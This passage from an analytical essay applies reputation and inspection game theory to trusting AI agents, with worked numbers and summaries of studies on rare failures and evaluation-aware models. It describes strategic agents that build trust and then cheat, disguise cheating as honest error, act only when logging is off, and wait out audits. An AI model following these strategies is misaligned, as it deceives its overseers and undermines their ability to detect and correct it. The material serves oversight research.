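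Stronger suspicion also lasts much longer when monitoring is poor. Suppose again that the agent always works honestly. If the principal sees everything, there can be at most 43 tasks on which it expects cheating with a probability of 10% or more. With d = 0.05 and f = 0.01, the limit is about 7,200 tasks on average. An agent with a horizon of 1,000 tasks could then be under suspicion for its whole deployment, and Fudenberg and Levine's guarantee would be worth little to it.

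The principal can predict the agent's behavior with little error without knowing its type. In the 1,000-task contract above, the firm perfectly predicts the agent's behavior on the first 993 tasks while the agent's reputation stays at 1%.

### Why the imitation cannot last

Cripps and colleagues proved that a strategic agent can't keep its reputation forever under noisy monitoring, because principals almost surely learn that it is strategic.

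The proof assumes, for contradiction, that the agent is strategic but the principals never become sure of it. Their belief must still converge, because rational people never expect their own belief to rise or fall on average, and any belief with this property that stays between 0 and 1 converges. If it settles at, say, an 80% probability that the agent is aligned, new reports no longer change it, which is possible only if both types are now equally likely to produce each kind of report. The principals must therefore expect even a strategic agent to work honestly on practically every task, so they trust it fully.

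But a single lapse hardly changes a settled belief, so a strategic agent cheats. The principals were then wrong to expect honest work from it. This contradicts the claim that both types had come to behave alike, so the belief can't settle above zero.

In the game above, suppose that the agent's reputation is 90% and that principals expect a strategic agent to cheat on 1% of tasks. A bad report then lowers the reputation only to 89.6%. If the agent cheated at that constant rate, its reputation would eventually fall to about 1%, but only after about 77,000 tasks. Online markets provide some evidence that an established reputation is hard to damage. *Trust and Betrayals* cites studies finding that one recent negative rating has no significant effect on the sales or prices of a seller with many positive ones.

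If principals could observe every action, by contrast, the imitation could go on forever. A single act of cheating would prove that the agent is strategic and end the trust, so the agent would always have a lot to lose.

A principal who hides her beliefs can still be exploited. *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) shows that a strategic agent's reputation disappears even when it faces a single long-lived principal whose belief depends partly on things the agent can't observe. The agent can exploit a settled belief only if it knows the belief has settled, but it can learn this from her actions. If she keeps acting as though she were convinced that the agent is trustworthy, the agent eventually becomes sure that she trusts it and takes advantage.

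The theorem also implies that an aligned agent's reputation rises to 100%. If principals could stay 80% sure of an agent forever, one in five of the agents that reached this point would have to be strategic. But strategic agents almost surely end up with a reputation of zero, so any reputation that doesn't fall to zero must rise to 100%.

#### Two results that seem to conflict

Fudenberg and Levine found that a reputation is valuable to a patient agent, while Cripps and colleagues found that it disappears. The results are compatible because Fudenberg and Levine fix the agent's initial reputation and consider ever more patient agents, whereas Cripps and colleagues fix the agent's patience, however great, and let the relationship go on. The lower a reputation falls, the more patient the agent must be for rebuilding it to be worthwhile. At any given δ, the reputation therefore eventually falls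 too low for Fudenberg and Levine's guarantee to apply.

In the game above, every equilibrium with a patient enough agent begins with a long stretch of mostly honest work and trust. Cripps and colleagues show, under a technical assumption, that in some equilibria a strategic agent almost certainly ends up cheating on every task while the principals stay guarded. In those equilibria, early principals get close to 3 per task and late ones get 1, so principals would have good reason to care about their place in the queue.

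The theorem gives no date by which principals will know the agent's type. In their later paper, Cripps and colleagues show that reputations disappear at a rate that is uniform across equilibria. So for a given prior, δ and quality of monitoring, the same date applies to every equilibrium, though it could be extremely distant.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that evidence never stops arriving, because every task produces a free report whether or not the principal trusts the agent. But a firm that stops delegating or stops checking receives no more reports, so its belief about the agent stops changing.

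The reports must also distinguish between all of the agent's possible actions, so that someone who saw enough reports could work out how often the agent took each action. This condition fails if an AI system can cheat without leaving a trace in the reports. The system could then keep cheating in that way indefinitely without damaging its reputation.

No report can be conclusive, since every report that can follow cheating can also follow honest work. Reports can be inconclusive even when principals see every action. If the trustworthy type also lapses at random on a quarter of its tasks, a single lapse no longer proves that the agent is strategic, and the theorem still holds.

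The agent's type and discount factor must stay fixed, and the discount factor must be below 1. Without discounting, even a tiny change in the principals' belief could matter to the agent, because its effects on the distant future would count in full.

Principals must also have one clearly best response to the commitment type, and the strategic agent must want to depart from that type's conduct when principals respond that way. Without this condition, a reputation can be permanent. For example, if a bad report follows cheating 70% of the time rather than 50% (q = 0.3), an agent with δ above about 0.83 can permanently keep a reputation for cheating on a random half of its tasks. Principals are indifferent between trusting such an agent and staying guarded, so they can reward it by trusting it much more often after good reports.

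The theorem similarly does not cover a firm that has committed to withdrawing after any alarm, because withdrawing is not its best response to an aligned agent. This rule can keep a strategic agent honest for as long as the relationship lasts, in which case the firm never learns the agent's type.

### Cheating that passes for error

Bénabou and Laroque (1992) studied market insiders whose forecasts are sometimes wrong by accident. Because investors can't tell a lie from an honest mistake, such an insider can get away with deliberately misleading them now and then.

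The same thing can happen in the game above. Suppose principals expect a strategic agent to cheat on 10% of its tasks. A bad report lowers the agent's reputation from 90% to about 86.5%, and between seven and eight good reports restore it. An honest agent gets nine good reports for every bad one, so its reputation tends to rise. An agent that cheats on 10% of tasks gets only about six good reports per bad one, so its reputation slowly falls, but it never has to explain more than a few extra mistakes. An AI system that already makes many honest mistakes could hide occasional deliberate ones in the same way.

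Cripps and colleagues say that the insider in Bénabou and Laroque's model eventually reveals its type, while Pei writes in *Trust and Betrayals* that the public never fully learns it. These descriptions could both be correct if the public's belief keeps getting closer to the truth without ever reaching certainty.

### When every type would gain by cheating

An agent that never cheats, whatever the incentives, may not exist. In Pei's *Trust and Betrayals*, every type of agent gains by cheating. On each task, the agent earns 1 if it cheats, 1 − θ if it works honestly and 0 if the principal doesn't delegate. The agent's hidden type is θ, the payoff it gives up by working honestly instead of cheating, which lies between 0 and 1. Principals observe the outcome of every earlier task without error.

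Suppose principals delegate when honest work is at least 50% likely, and θ is either 0.2 or 0.6. If principals knew the agent's type, an agent with θ = 0.2 could earn at most 0.8 per task on average, and one with θ = 0.6 at most 0.4. When the type is hidden, Pei's formula implies that a patient agent with θ = 0.6 can earn up to about 0.62. The agent with θ = 0.2 gains nothing from having its type hidden, since it has no better type to imitate.

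In the equilibrium that Pei constructs, the low-cost type sometimes cheats too. This doesn't reduce its payoff, and it makes cheating by the high-cost type less revealing. The agent can therefore lose some of its reputation and rebuild it many times. This phase ends after a finite number of tasks. From then on, both types work honestly whenever the principal delegates, because cheating even once would end delegation permanently. Since the types now behave identically, principals learn nothing more about which one they face, and in some cases they still consider both possible.

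This doesn't contradict the theorem of Cripps and colleagues, because Pei's principals observe outcomes without noise. Pei also chose this equilibrium because it is close to the best possible one for the agent, so it shows that learning can fail, not that it must. The principals' ignorance of the agent's type would matter mainly if a task offered an unusually large gain from cheating, which might tempt one type and not the other.

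#### Knowing the type and trusting it anyway

Even a principal who learns that her agent is strategic may have no reason to stop trusting it. In Pei's model of short memories, each principal knows only how many times the agent lapsed in its last K tasks, not when it lapsed or how long it has been working.

Suppose a strategic agent lapses exactly once in every K tasks. A principal who sees one lapse in the record knows the agent isn't the commitment type, which never lapses. But she puts the chance of a lapse on her own task at only about 1/K, which may be too low to make her refuse. If she trusts any agent that is at least 90% likely to work honestly, an agent with K = 100 could lapse up to ten times as often and keep her trust.

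A longer memory lets more principals see each lapse, but it also weakens their reason to punish it. Pei finds that when the memory length K is below a certain cutoff, a patient agent behaves well on almost every task in every equilibrium. A firm that judges its agent by an average over many thousands of tasks could therefore be worse at deterring occasional cheating than one that looks only at the last few. But the finding assumes that principals don't know the order of events, which a firm with detailed logs usually would.

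### When concern for reputation destroys trust

So far, concern for its reputation has made the agent behave better, at least for a while, but Ely and Välimäki (2003) described a situation in which this concern makes a well-meaning agent useless. A mechanic finds out whether a car needs a new engine or only a tune-up. An honest mechanic wants to do the right repair, while a dishonest one always replaces the engine. Motorists know which repairs the mechanic has done but not whether they were necessary.

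Every engine replacement makes the mechanic look worse. An honest mechanic who cares enough about future business begins to do tune-ups even on cars that need a new engine. Motorists foresee this and stay away, and if the mechanic is very patient, he loses almost all his business. Without customers, he does no repairs that motorists could learn from, so nobody finds out that he was honest.

A coding agent could face the same problem if some tasks require an action that looks like cheating. Suppose half of its tasks require it to copy customer data to another server, and a bad agent copies the data every time. If the firm thinks there is a 10% chance that its agent is bad, a single transfer raises that to 18%. A good agent that expects to be dismissed when the chance reaches 15% will refuse to copy the data even when the task requires it. The firm then has an agent that won't do half of its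 tasks, and any transfer it sees proves that the agent is bad.

The honest mechanic is not an aligned agent in the strict sense used so far, because he changes his conduct to protect his future. An agent that always did the right repair would avoid this trap only if motorists knew that it didn't care about its reputation. A developer who trains an AI system to avoid anything that looks suspicious could accidentally produce the mechanic's behaviour.

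Small imperfections in the trustworthy type can also make a reputation harder to build, if the principal has something else to learn about the agent. In an example from Pei's *Reputation for Playing Mixed Actions* (2021), buyers care about both a seller's effort and a hidden, permanent feature of its product. If the commitment type always puts in high effort, a patient seller with a good product can guarantee itself a payoff of 1. If that type very occasionally puts in only intermediate effort, there is an equilibrium in which the same seller gets 1/2, however patient it is. In that equilibrium, high effort makes buyers suspect one kind of inferior product and intermediate effort makes them suspect another, so neither helps the seller. These rare slips make hardly any difference when buyers care only about effort.

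### When the type can change

An AI system's type may change, since its developer can retrain it or replace it with a new version while the principal keeps using it under the same name. Cripps and colleagues suggest that a model of lasting reputations should include something that keeps renewing uncertainty about the agent's type.

Suppose that on every task there is a 0.1% chance that the developer replaces the agent without the principal's knowledge, and that half of all replacements are aligned and half are strategic. The principal can then never be certain which type of agent she has. Whatever the record, there is at least a 0.05% chance that an aligned agent has just taken over, and at least the same chance that a strategic one has.

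A strategic agent can rebuild from a reputation as low as 0.05%. If it works honestly from then on, Gossner's argument limits the principal's total prediction error to 7.6 units, plus about 0.001 per task to allow for further replacements. Over the next 1,000 tasks, the limit is 8.6 units, less than twice that for an agent with a 1% initial reputation and a fixed type. A principal can therefore reasonably forgive past misconduct because the agent may have changed, but a strategic agent can exploit this reasoning.

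Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson (2012), in *Impermanent Types and Permanent Reputations*, study how reputations can last when types change. According to Pei, they count a reputation as sustainable if the agent can secure its commitment payoff after any history, not just at the start of the relationship. Changing types can also produce cycles. According to *Trust and Betrayals*, each betrayal of public trust in Phelan's (2006) model reduces the government's reputation to its lowest level. The government then rebuilds its reputation, and the cycle can continue forever.

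The main consequence for the principal is that evidence goes out of date. If each task carries a 0.1% chance of replacement, today's agent has a 37% chance of having been at work 1,000 tasks ago, and less than a 1% chance of having been there 5,000 tasks ago. In this model, the older parts of a long clean record carry almost no information about the present agent. A real successor usually shares much of its predecessor's training, so an old record probably keeps some of its value, but the principal can't tell how much from the record alone.

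A principal who knows when the updates happen can start a new record at each one. This keeps the evidence about different versions separate, but she begins each record with no evidence. If updates come every 1,000 tasks, each version is replaced long before the 77,000 tasks needed to expose the agent in the earlier example that cheated on 1% of its tasks.

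## How much a clean record proves about a rare cheater

Cripps and colleagues' theorem gives no time by which a strategic agent will be exposed, but a principal can estimate one if she assumes that a misaligned agent cheats at random on a fixed share of its tasks, however closely she watches it. This assumption ignores the strategic behaviour described in the previous section and makes her job easier, because an agent that adapts to her checks is harder to expose.

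### What each clean task adds

Let p be the prior probability that the agent is aligned, q the share of tasks on which a misaligned agent cheats, and d the detection probability. On any one task, the principal catches a misaligned agent with probability qd. If the tasks are independent, the agent gets through n of them undetected with probability (1 − qd)^n. An aligned agent always produces a clean record, provided that honest work never raises an alarm. Bayes' rule then gives

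P(aligned after n clean tasks) = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − qd)^n).

Each clean task therefore multiplies the odds that the agent is aligned by 1/(1 − qd), or roughly 1 + qd. Raising the odds tenfold takes about 2.3/(qd) clean tasks, where 2.3 is the natural logarithm of 10.

Suppose the firm's coding agent, if misaligned, would cheat on one task in 10,000, and the firm has a 10% chance of catching each cheat (d = 0.1). It then takes about 230,000 clean tasks for the odds that the agent is aligned to rise tenfold. A firm that starts out 50% confident that the agent is aligned would be 50.25% confident after 1,000 clean tasks, 91% after 230,000 and 99% after 460,000. A misaligned agent would cheat about 23 times in 230,000 tasks, and there is a one in ten chance that the firm would catch none of them.

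Even this is optimistic, because the firm won't know q. Suppose it thinks q could be anything from 1 in 100 million to 1, and gives each factor of ten in that range the same weight. A million clean tasks then raise its probability that the agent is aligned from 50% to only 74%, and ten million raise it to 82%. If the firm had known that q was 1 in 10,000, a million clean tasks would have raised the odds about 22,000-fold. The increase is smaller when q is unknown because clean tasks quickly rule out frequent cheaters but not rare ones.

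False alarms make it much harder to tell a misaligned agent from an aligned one, unless the firm can investigate every alarm and identify the false ones. With a false-alarm rate of f = 0.01, an aligned agent sets off an alarm on 1% of its tasks and the misaligned one on 1.0009%. The firm would need about 490 million tasks to separate these rates by even two standard deviations, and it would have to know its false-alarm rate to better than one part in a thousand.

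### The rule of three

A principal who would rather not choose a prior can ask which rates of cheating her record makes implausible. Let r be the chance that she detects cheating on any given task. The chance that she detects none in n tasks is (1 − r)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and taking logarithms gives

n ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small r, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so r ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three. If n trials produce no events, the rate is at most about 3/n with 95% confidence, because any higher rate would produce at least one event in more than 95% of records of that length. For 99% confidence, the bound is 4.6/n.

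But r is the rate of detected cheating, which is qd, where q is the fraction of tasks on which the agent cheats and d is the chance that the principal catches each act. After 1,000 clean tasks she can conclude that qd is at most 0.003. If she catches every act, the agent cheats on at most 0.3% of tasks. If she catches one in ten, it could be cheating on up to 3% of tasks, and if she catches one in a hundred, up to 30%. When d is below 0.003, the record doesn't limit q at all.

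If d is unknown, q therefore remains unknown, however long the record. An unknown d also limits how far the posterior can rise. Suppose the principal starts with a 50% probability that the agent is aligned and thinks that half of all misaligned agents would cheat in a way her checks never catch. Clean tasks can rule out the detectable half, but they can never raise her probability that the agent is aligned above 67%.

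She can only solve this by measuring d separately, for example by planting known violations and counting how many her reviewers notice. Anthropic's study of planted commands, described earlier, made this kind of measurement and found d = 0.136. With that value, 1,000 clean tasks would put an upper bound of about 2.2% on q, but the bound would be looser if the agent disguised its cheating.

OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had to make an assumption about d to get a bound of this kind. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, they examined about 700,000 samples of GPT-5.4's ChatGPT traffic, found no new type of misbehaviour, and concluded that any new type occurred at a rate below about 0.003%. The rule of three would give 0.0004%. Their bound is looser because they assumed the audit could miss a new type that appeared fewer than ten times,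 and because they allowed for up to ten new types.

However, they assumed that the audit never misses above that threshold of ten instances. If it recognised only one instance in ten and still needed to recognise ten, the bound would rise to about 0.03%. The evidence for the audit's sensitivity is slight. In a retrospective test, it picked out one fairly common fault, in which an earlier model used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues also note that graders often need the model's written reasoning to recognise deception, and that future models may reason less openly. If they do, d would fall without any visible change in the record.

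### Ten million tasks a day

Even a tiny rate of cheating can add up to many acts when an AI system does a lot of work. Suppose a developer's agents do 10 million tasks a day. With q at 1 in 10,000 and d at 0.1, they would cheat 1,000 times a day, and 900 of those acts would go undetected. But the other 100 would be detected, about one every 15 minutes, so the clean record would soon end.

Lower rates are harder to exclude. After n clean tasks, the expected number of undetected acts per day could be as high as

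10,000,000 × (3/n) × (1 − d)/d.

The table gives this upper limit for three lengths of record.

| Clean record | d = 0.5 | d = 0.1 | d = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million tasks | 30 | 270 | 2,970 |
| 10 million tasks (one day) | 3 | 27 | 297 |
| 1 billion tasks (100 days) | 0.03 | 0.27 | 3 |

With d = 0.01, even 100 clean days are compatible with about three undetected acts every day. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm one act can do. It would hardly matter if each act were a slightly careless piece of code, but it would matter if each were the theft of a customer database.

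The count also depends on what qualifies as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies failure rates by query volume in the same way, using 9,000 responses from each model. How the models compared depended on whether gibberish, for instance, counted as a failure.

### Pooling the records of many copies

No single firm is likely to give its agent a billion tasks, but an AI developer may have thousands of customers using copies of the same model. If 10,000 firms each have a clean record of 1,000 tasks and report it to the developer, the pooled record covers 10 million tasks. The bound on qd then falls from 3 in 1,000 to 3 in 10 million. A manager can't pool evidence this way about human employees, because one accountant's honesty is weak evidence about another's.

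The gain from pooling depends on the copies behaving alike. Copies of a model share the same weights (the numbers that training sets), but each firm gives its copy different instructions, tools and data. The pooled record limits the average rate of cheating across the 10,000 firms to 3 in 10 million. If the model cheats only in one firm's setting, all of that cheating falls within the firm's 1,000 tasks, and the rate there could be 10,000 times the average, or 3 in 1,000. The firm could have got the same bound from its own record, so pooling doesn't lower it.

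Pooling is also risky because, if the copies behave alike, whatever makes one of them cheat may make them all cheat.

A pooled record also helps little if future tasks differ from past ones. Williams and colleagues tested candidate models before release by taking real conversations with an earlier model and having the candidate write the next response. Their predicted rates of misbehaviour were usually within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. But for the calculator fault in GPT-5.4, they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Apparently the main cause was that the test environment didn't match the real one. They add that new tools or new uses could change the tasks more sharply than anything in their data.

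Some failures are too rare to show up reliably in such a sample. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations has less than a 10% chance of containing it.

### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

So far, we have considered only whether the model cheated on each task. A developer who can run the same task repeatedly may learn more, because she can see how close the model came to misbehaving. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) builds a forecasting method on this idea. It defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a randomly sampled response to it shows the behaviour in question. A query that has never produced a bad response may still have an elicitation probability of one in a million or one in a hundred.

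Most of the danger in a large deployment often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, so Jones and colleagues forecast how high these will go. They convert each elicitation probability p (not the prior) into a score, −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, implies that under fairly general conditions the highest scores follow one of a few standard patterns. They assume the pattern in which the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls linearly as the score rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to higher scores.

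Suppose that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. On the straight line, each tenfold step in rarity shrinks the exponent by the same proportion, here a third. One query in 10,000 should then have a probability of at least about 0.2%, and one in 100,000 at least about 1.7%. A developer who had tested 1,000 queries and seen no failures would still have good reason to expect failures in a large deployment.

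To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries asking for instructions on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then used a few hundred queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among tens of thousands. When they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were within that range, and about a third of the forecasts were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, forecast too low 72% of the time.

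They also tested whether different standing instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The forecast of the highest probability of such an answer was off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 on questions where no instruction in the test set had pushed that probability above one half, which are the questions that matter for a clean record.

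A factor of ten is a wide margin, but the rule of three applied to 900 clean queries can't predict any rise. Two other reservations are larger. To save computation, most of the tests on dangerous substances measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, not of any harmful answer. Jones and colleagues also assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, though they recognise that adversaries adapt and that users find new uses for a model.

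#### Work since 2025

The forecast may be wrong even when both sets come from the same source. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied it to real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tested. They show mathematically that part of the error is noise, which no change to the model can remove. The rest depends on the model, and it can be large when a small test set happens to lack a rare kind of input that produces the worst failures. In that case the straight line describes only the common inputs.

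Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model so that its worst scores do follow the line. In two artificial settings, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. But the training needs a large collection of inputs, and it presumably doesn't help with a kind of input that is also missing from that collection.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to measure elicitation probabilities with fewer samples. The method alters a model's internal activity so that harmful answers become common, then corrects for the change. For example, if the altered model gives a harmful answer half the time, and the original is 5,000 times less likely to give those answers, the original's rate is 1 in 10,000. The method can estimate a rate of that size from 500 samples, while direct sampling takes 10 to 20 times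 as many.

Their results also show how little one answer reveals. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when asked 10,000 times. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the worst of 25 innocent paraphrases raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. A clean record on one wording of a task may therefore be a poor guide to how a model will respond to another wording.

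Angell and colleagues' method needs access to a model's internals, which most principals don't have. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of rare events from responses alone. They break a rare event into a chain of more common ones, as a one-in-a-million event might be broken into six one-in-ten steps. At each step they keep the prompts that produced the most severe results and search near them for worse ones. This worked with as few as 200 queries for excessively long and repetitive responses. But the behaviour must come in degrees, so that partial results can guide the search. An agent that either copies a database or doesn't may produce no partial results. Eshra and colleagues also caution that their probabilities apply to an artificial set of prompts and don't estimate rates in real use.

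It is still hard to produce examples of a behaviour that ordinary sampling rarely finds. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tested methods for doing this, and no earlier training method beat the simple baseline of collecting real examples by ordinary sampling and training the model on them. When the behaviour is very rare, that baseline has few examples to train on.

All these methods also depend on recognising misbehaviour when it occurs. Angell and colleagues use a language model as the judge, and acknowledge that a capable misaligned system could cause harm that the judge misses.

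### When more data cannot help

Suppose the coding agent copies customer data only when the firm's logging is switched off. Logging was on for every task in the record, so q was zero throughout, and an aligned agent would have produced the same record. Each clean task multiplies the odds by 1, so the firm is as uncertain after a billion tasks as it was at the start.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states the general result as a theorem. It applies when an evaluator observes an agent in a limited set of situations and some possible agents can respond to clues about whether they are being evaluated. If two possible agents behave identically in every observed situation but differently in some others, no test based on the observed behaviour can tell them apart.

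The probability of any observed sequence of events depends on what the evaluator does and how the agent responds. Both are the same for the two agents, so every possible record is equally likely under either one. Any rule for classifying agents from their records will therefore give each classification equally often for both.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with two simulated agents that cross a grid containing deadly lava. One avoided the lava with or without guardrails, while the other took risky shortcuts whenever there were few guardrails. In the test layouts, guardrails always marked the safe path, and across 100,000 test runs the agents failed at almost the same rate, 0.009% and 0.008%. When guardrails were present only half the time, the careful agent failed in 0.024% of runs and the other in 48%.

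#### What the theorem assumes

The proof assumes that two agents with the same record can act differently outside it, and the conclusion follows nearly by definition. Neither agent needs to be able to recognise an evaluation. In this form the problem affects every prediction from past experience, as Santos-Grueiro acknowledges by comparing it to the way any finite evidence fits more than one scientific theory. People still rely on track records despite this problem, for example when they cross a bridge that has stood for decades.

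How much a clean record can prove therefore depends on how probable the conditional cheater was initially. Suppose a principal assigns a 90% probability to the agent being aligned, 9% to it cheating at random, and 1% to it cheating only under a condition the record doesn't cover. A long clean record can rule out the random cheater, which raises her probability of alignment to at most 98.9%. If she had started with 60% for the aligned agent and 30% for the conditional cheater, the limit would be 67%.

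To show that real models can behave conditionally, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, with about 1,500 examples. It learned to output one label when told in its instructions that it was being evaluated and another when told that it was deployed. On new prompts it chose the right label every time. This shows that such an agent is possible and easy to make on purpose, but it is little evidence that ordinary training would produce one. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the statements about evaluation and deployment, the model gave the intended label in only 15.9% of cases.

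If the hidden condition is whether the agent is being evaluated, a principal can make her tests harder to recognise. Santos-Grueiro proves that the probability of any kind of action differs between testing and deployment by at most √(2I), where I measures how much the agent's observations reveal about which of the two it is in. When I is zero, the agent must behave the same way in both.

Traditional evaluations are easy to tell apart from real use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from traditional evaluations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. If I is the information an AI has about whether it is being tested, the gap between its cheating rates in tests and in real use can be at most √(2I). Here that limit exceeds 1, so it excludes nothing. Their simulated deployments, which start from real conversations,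 looked much more like real use. But to rule out a gap of 1 in 10,000, I would have to be below about 5 billionths of a nat (a unit in which perfect recognition scores 0.69). A test can therefore be very realistic and still leave room for rare cheating. Realism also doesn't help if the AI cheats only under some other condition that never occurred in testing, such as a particular customer or date.

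#### Evidence from inside the model

Santos-Grueiro's main response to the theorem is to add the model's internal activity to the record. An aligned agent and a conditional cheater may process the same task differently even when they produce the same output, in which case an evaluator who sees the processing can tell them apart.

Suppose a test of a model's internals gives a warning for 80% of misaligned models and 5% of aligned ones. A result with no warning then multiplies the odds of alignment by 0.95/0.20, or 4.75. In the example at the start of this section, that is as much evidence as about 156,000 clean tasks would provide. If the test works on conditional cheaters, it also provides evidence in cases where clean tasks would provide none.

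Those error rates are hard to establish. Researchers can measure them on models they have deliberately trained to misbehave, but a model that became misaligned by accident might look different inside. Repeating the test on the same model may also add little evidence, because each repetition could miss the same thing. The theorem applies again if the two agents' internal activity is identical on every task examined, which might happen if the mechanism for cheating stays inactive until the condition that triggers it arises.

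Inspecting the weights is more promising, since whatever would make the agent cheat under that condition must already be in them. But Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim that present methods can guarantee finding it.

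## What happens when checking is costly

A principal can raise the detection probability d by auditing more tasks, but audits take up her reviewers' time. She gains less from an audit when the agent is less likely to cheat, so good behavior gives her less reason to check. If she then checks less, a strategic agent has less reason to behave well.

### The inspection game

Game theorists study this conflict in the inspection game. In its simplest form, the agent decides whether to cheat on a single task, and the firm decides whether to audit without knowing what the agent did. Compared with working honestly, the agent gains g by cheating if the firm doesn't audit and loses P if it does. An audit costs the firm c, and saves it B if the agent cheated. We assume for now that an audit always finds cheating, and that B is the whole loss the cheating would cause.

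If the firm were sure to audit, the agent would not cheat, and the audit would be a waste of money. If the firm were sure not to audit, the agent would cheat, and the firm would then want to audit. In equilibrium both sides therefore randomise, each at the rate that leaves the other indifferent. When the firm audits with probability a, the agent expects (1 − a)g − aP from cheating, which is zero if

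a = g/(g + P).

When the agent cheats with probability x, an audit saves the firm xB on average, which equals its cost if

x = c/B.

With c = 1 and B = 100, the agent cheats 1% of the time. If g = 5 and P = 20, the firm audits 20% of the time. Raising the penalty P to 95 reduces the audit rate to 5%, but the agent still cheats 1% of the time, because the firm responds to the harsher penalty by cutting audits until cheating is as attractive as before.

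The rate of cheating depends on the firm's own payoff. Halving the cost of an audit halves the rate, while making audits less reliable raises it. If audits caught only one in ten cases of cheating, the agent would have to cheat 10% of the time before audits were worth their cost.

In this equilibrium, the firm loses 1 on average whether it audits or not, because an audit costs 1 and skipping it means a 1% chance of losing 100.

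A strategic agent can cheat more often when it has a good reputation. If the firm believes there is a probability p that the agent is aligned, it is indifferent about auditing when the overall chance of cheating is c/B, so a strategic agent cheats with probability (c/B)/(1 − p). If c/B is 1%, that probability is 2% when p is 50% and 10% when p is 90%. Once p exceeds 99%, the firm doesn't audit at all and a strategic agent always cheats.

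### The belief at which audits stop

When the firm delegates many tasks, its audits also provide evidence about the agent's type. But a principal who considers only the present task ignores the value of that evidence. Suppose again that a misaligned agent cheats at random on a share q of its tasks, and let s be the chance that an audit finds cheating when it is there. If finding it averts a loss of L, she audits while

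(1 − p)·q·s·L > c.

With q = 0.0001, s = 0.1, L = 1,000,000 and c = 1, the left side is 10(1 − p), so she stops auditing when p reaches 0.9. If she started at 50%, this takes about 220,000 clean audits. Her belief then stays at 90% no matter how long she uses the agent, unless she learns of harm some other way.

If her prior was accurate, one in ten of the agents that reach this point is misaligned. A misaligned agent causes a loss of a million once in 10,000 tasks, or 100 per task on average. Averaged over all the agents she trusts, the loss is 10 per task. She still doesn't audit, because an audit would prevent only a tenth of that loss and would cost as much as it saved.

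The rarer the cheating, the sooner she gives up, as the table shows for the same s, L and c.

| Share of tasks on which a misaligned agent cheats | Belief at which audits stop | Clean audits needed from a 50% prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | about 46,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | about 220,000 |
| 1 in 50,000 | 50% | none, since she never starts |

At a cheating rate of 1 in 100,000, she wouldn't audit any agent, however suspicious she was. Better audits help. If s were 0.2 instead of 0.1, a principal facing an agent that cheats 1 time in 10,000 would keep auditing until she was 95% confident, which would take about 147,000 audits.

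#### Taking a longer view

A principal who thinks ahead has more reason to audit, because catching a misaligned agent also prevents its future cheating. Suppose she can replace it at no cost with an agent that never cheats. If she expects to delegate another million tasks, she would lose about 100 million by keeping the misaligned agent. Catching it is worth 101 million instead of 1 million, so she keeps auditing until p is about 99.9%, which takes about 690,000 clean audits.

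This moves the stopping point but doesn't remove it. As long as the future losses are finite, another audit stops being worth its cost at some level of confidence short of certainty. The benefit of auditing also shrinks if the replacement might be no better. A firm that replaces one copy of a model with another copy gains very little from catching the first.

Unlike this random cheater, a strategic agent that knew the rule could work honestly through all the audits and cheat once they stopped. Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on the agent's discount factor and how much it can take afterwards.

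#### Paying to see the past

A similar problem arises when the principal keeps changing. *Information Acquisition and Reputation Dynamics* (Liu, 2011) studies a firm that is either good or opportunistic and serves one customer after another. Each customer has to pay to see how the firm treated earlier ones. The opportunistic firm builds up a reputation, exploits it and then restores it.

How long the firm has to stay honest depends on how far back customers look. For example, if nobody pays to see more than the last 20 transactions, then after 20 honest ones even the most careful customer finds a clean record. The firm then cheats the customers who trust it most and starts again. Liu (2006), in a working paper of the same title, found this cycle in every equilibrium of a wide class of reputation games. The customers randomise how much of the record they buy, much as the firm in the inspection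 game randomises its audits.

In Pei's model of short memories, described earlier, the length of the visible record is fixed. Here customers choose how far back to look, and nobody finds the old records worth reading. Companies that shared a complete database of an AI agent's past conduct could have the same problem if each had to pay its own staff to search it.

### Trust as reduced monitoring

The models so far assume that principals calculate the value of each check. People may instead follow a rule of thumb, checking closely at first and less often once things have gone well. Han, Perret and Powers (2020), in *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, asked when such a rule would survive in competition with other rules.

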